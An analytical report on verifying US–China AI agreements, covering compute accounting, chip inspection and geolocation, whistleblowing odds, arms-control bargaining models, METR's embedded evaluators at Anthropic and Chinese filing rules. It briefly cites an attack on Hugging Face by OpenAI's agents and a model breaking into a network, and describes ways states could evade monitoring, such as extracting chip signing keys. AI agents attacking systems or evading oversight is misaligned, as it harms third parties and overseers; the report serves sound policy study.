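Inspectors can check records of computing use much as auditors check a company's accounts. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days it has 72 million chip-hours available. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million of them. If inspectors can confirm how 60 million were used, the remaining 12 million are far too few for that training run. But they would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, which takes about 7 million. Six data centres, each with 12 million unconfirmed chip-hours, could also complete the larger run together.

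Inspectors could confirm the records by repeating a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also use power meters to estimate how much the chips had worked in total. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state trying to hide a large training run would spread it over many sites, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small ones. Better algorithms make this harder because they let developers reach a dangerous level of ability with less computing.

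Physical inspection is much simpler. Inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. These chips could still run a model for users, but could not be combined efficiently with other groups to train a large one. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code, which makes this one of the more attractive proposals for a government that wants to protect its secrets.

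A chip could report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer than it is. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, since anyone who extracts it can have a different device reply instead. A government would also have to trust whoever made the chip. Separate devices that read the data passing between chips might avoid the need for that trust, and engineers could add some versions to existing hardware.

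The chance that a whistleblower comes forward rises with the number of people who know about a violation. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one does is 98 per cent when 200 people know and 18 per cent when ten do. As AI systems take over more of the work of building new ones, fewer people may need to know about a secret project, so whistleblowing could become a weaker method of verification.

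Two independent methods that each had an even chance of exposing B would together reach the necessary 75 per cent. Baker and colleagues recommend several largely independent layers for this reason, including interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. But interviews and whistleblower programmes can fail together, because both depend on insiders being willing to talk.

Most of these methods, however, are unsuitable for verifying C. Counting chips, for example, does not reveal whether a model has broken into a network. Verifying C would have to rely on evaluators, whistleblowers, intelligence and victims. The technical reviews concentrate on rules for large-scale computing, while the United States and China have mainly discussed incidents and the exchange of test practices. A delegation should therefore decide which promise it cares about before it asks for a verification method.

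### How soon the methods could work

| Review | Usable at once | Needs more work | What it assumes about governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources, and some to share them | Rules for computing in data centres | They use AI for military and intelligence work that they want to keep secret |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes and other methods that rely on people | Chip features, data taps and sensors | Some are determined to hide violations |
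| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspection | Most other methods | They strongly want an agreement, though some may still cheat |

The reviews differ most on what could work today. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules for computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Scher and Thiergart think verification is likely feasible for many agreements even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. These judgements can be reconciled because the technology needed depends on access. Simple methods can do much of the verification if governments open their data centres, but the technology has to improve first if they insist on protecting their secrets. The main uncertainty is therefore how much access delegations would allow.

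Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, whereas Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Baker and colleagues' caution seems right for a state that can punish informants' families. Scher and Thiergart also estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on hardware device in less than two years. Baker and colleagues describe plausible solutions to every technical problem they found, but warn that states could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers have made substantial progress.

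None of the three teams had tested a complete system on a state that was trying to cheat. Miles Brundage contributed to both the Oxford and RAND reviews, and Scher contributed to the Oxford review as well as his own, so agreement among the three deserves a little less weight than it would if they were fully independent.

### What an inspection gives away

Governments have long faced the same difficulty with weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring under an arms agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the monitoring side too great a military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. When the trade-off is severe, no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

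Their model compares the temptation to arm secretly with what the state would lose. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement without inspections can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × T − k

Here k is the cost of an attempt to arm and λ is its chance of success. T is how much better off the state is if it succeeds than if it is caught, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. S is the two sides' combined gain from the agreement. If λ is 0.1, T is 60, k is 1 and S is 20, the chance of detection must be at least 17 per cent to deter an attempt. If S is 40, 3 per cent is enough. The more the two sides gain from an agreement, the less monitoring it needs, because the other side can withhold more from a state that cheats.

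According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of armaments in general, while Britain feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. The powers still limited large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

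This history is discouraging for AI, because a spy satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot see what its chips are calculating. Harack and colleagues therefore think monitoring without the other side's cooperation is of limited use for rules about computing. The chips that can train a dangerous model can also serve ordinary customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma this creates for states, which may want to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian uses.

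To add the trade-off to the invented negotiation, suppose that B loses points when inspectors see its developers' secrets, and that it cannot get those points back if the agreement collapses. A 75 per cent chance of detection would still be needed to deter B from cheating.

| Arrangement | Chance of detecting a breach | Cost to B in lost secrets | B's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B reports on itself | 20% | 0 | 70 | B signs but has a reason to cheat |
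| An outside laboratory checks B's records | 60% | 4 | 66 | B signs but has a reason to cheat |
| Foreign inspectors work inside B's laboratories | 95% | 12 | 58 | B refuses to sign |

None of these arrangements works. A method with an 80 per cent chance of detection that took only 4 points from B would solve the problem, and researchers working on confidential verification are trying to build roughly that.

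Verification can be modelled like any other issue, with options that each delegation values differently. But the analyst should combine it with incident reporting into a single issue, because delegation C values mandatory reports much more when somebody can check them.

Delegations also care who does the checking. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold. China does not belong to the existing network and would probably object to it. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* instead calls for a UN process on verification and a certifying body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. That would suit many developing countries, but the United States has consistently opposed giving the UN such authority.

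Access to frontier models has become a sensitive issue in both Washington and Beijing. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department in 2026 ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two latest frontier models, citing national security. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that in October China proposed export controls on the weights and source code of its most advanced models, with an exemption for open-source technology already in the public domain. A government that restricts foreign customers is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors, though neither measure was about inspections. Even sending a closed Chinese model to a neutral laboratory for testing might require an export licence.

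### Embedded evaluators and Chinese filing

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea.

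Six METR employees started work at Anthropic in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic may remove material in a few categories, such as customer data. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that if METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content.

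This access goes well beyond testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the example does support the conclusion.

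The transparency–security trade-off arises even between an American company and an American non-profit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators instead of publishing it. Anthropic still normally withholds details of its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for competitors, and a Chinese government inspector could expect to see far less than they do.

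China has not proposed embedded monitors. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes China's system as relying on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. A company offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public generally files it with the cyberspace authorities, while an application that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration. Models that developers keep for their own use fall outside these rules, and lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover services sold only to businesses, according to a November 2026 guide from the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

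| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Chinese filing and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | METR, a private non-profit | The state |
| When | Continuously, including during training | Before a public launch, with possible inspections afterwards |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
| What is out of reach | Customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture | Models that the developer keeps for its own use |
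| Who learns the result | The public, apart from removed passages | Mainly the authorities |

Embedded evaluators have a clear advantage for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because it happened before any public launch. China has other relevant rules. A May 2026 policy requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard. But requiring safeguards does not put an outsider inside the company to check whether they work. The Chinese system is stronger on enforcement, because a company cannot withdraw its consent.

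If a US delegation asked China to copy the Anthropic arrangement, it would be asking China to let private organisations publish criticism of leading companies. China could likewise ask the United States to give a state regulator control over launches. It might be easier for each country to keep its own system and agree on what that system must cover, such as models in internal use. Neither government would then have to admit the other's inspectors, but each would have to trust the other's domestic checks. The US government could not reliably promise such coverage while access is voluntary, because a company could withdraw it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes requiring embedded evaluators under US law, which would remove that problem.

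### Certified products and states' promises

Domestic checks on AI developers are often conformity assessments, which determine whether a product, service or company meets the requirements in a standard. The developer may do the assessment itself, or an independent body may examine the evidence and issue a certificate. Verifying an international agreement means checking whether a state has kept its promise, and the two checks can produce different results.

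Suppose a country promises to have every frontier model tested before use. An independent laboratory correctly tests and certifies ten models, but the country's armed forces secretly use an eleventh that nobody has tested. The state has broken its promise even though all ten certificates are accurate. Now suppose the state promised only to enforce a testing law. If one company evades the law, gets caught and pays a fine, the state has kept its promise even though the company's product failed the assessment.

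A company usually submits its product for certification willingly because it wants to sell it. A state that is hiding something has no such reason, so other governments also have to look for what it did not submit. They also need a way to act on what they find, but they can only protest, retaliate or leave the agreement, whereas a certifier can withdraw a certificate.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) uses "verification" broadly, for confirming that parties comply with safety standards as well as transparency commitments. In a negotiation it is safer to use separate terms for certification and inspection, because a delegation in SC 42 that supports outside certification of products has not agreed to let foreigners inspect its government's data centres. An analyst should not code support for one as support for the other. Certificates can still make a state's promise easier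 to check, especially if other countries recognise the laboratory and can compare its list of models with what they know from other sources.

### Starting with information exchange

Some advocates want verification to come early because they doubt that promises mean much without it. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that suitable tools would let the two countries slow AI development without having to trust each other. The calculation for B supports this view where a state would gain by cheating. For example, a state that secretly broke a promise to slow down could take the lead.

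The agreement on human control of military decisions that Bessent announced in November has the same weakness. Harack and colleagues expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work, because states guard their weapons closely. A delegation should give such a pledge few points if the pledge's value depends on the other side's compliance. The pledge may still be useful at home, where officers or legislators can cite it against a risky proposal.

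But some exchanges need little verification. If one government warns another about a flaw in power grid software, the recipient can look for the flaw. If it shares a method for testing models, the recipient can run the test. Two governments that agree on a common format for incident alerts gain nothing by secretly using a different one. In all these cases the gain from a breach is close to zero, so the required chance of detection is too. Silence is harder to check, because it may mean that nothing happened or that the other government decided not to report an incident.

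An exchange can also build the confidence that a stronger agreement needs. Suppose C thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B would report all its incidents and a 30 per cent chance that it would report only a random half of them, and C regards half-reporting as worthless. During a trial period, C learns of two incidents from its own sources and finds that B reported both. B would be certain to do this if it reported everything, but would have only a 25 per cent chance of doing so if it reported half. C's confidence rises to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25), or just over 90 per cent, which is enough for it to accept the package. But if B can guess which incidents C will hear about, it can report only those, so C should not become more confident.

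The stronger case is for starting with information exchange and funding work on verification at the same time. IFP, an American think tank, recommends roughly this. It wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress in AI while both countries prepare ways to verify later commitments. Preparing early matters because the five years that Harack and colleagues estimate begin only when serious effort does. If governments don't fund the work until they want a binding limit, they may find that they can verify it only through inspections they will not allow.
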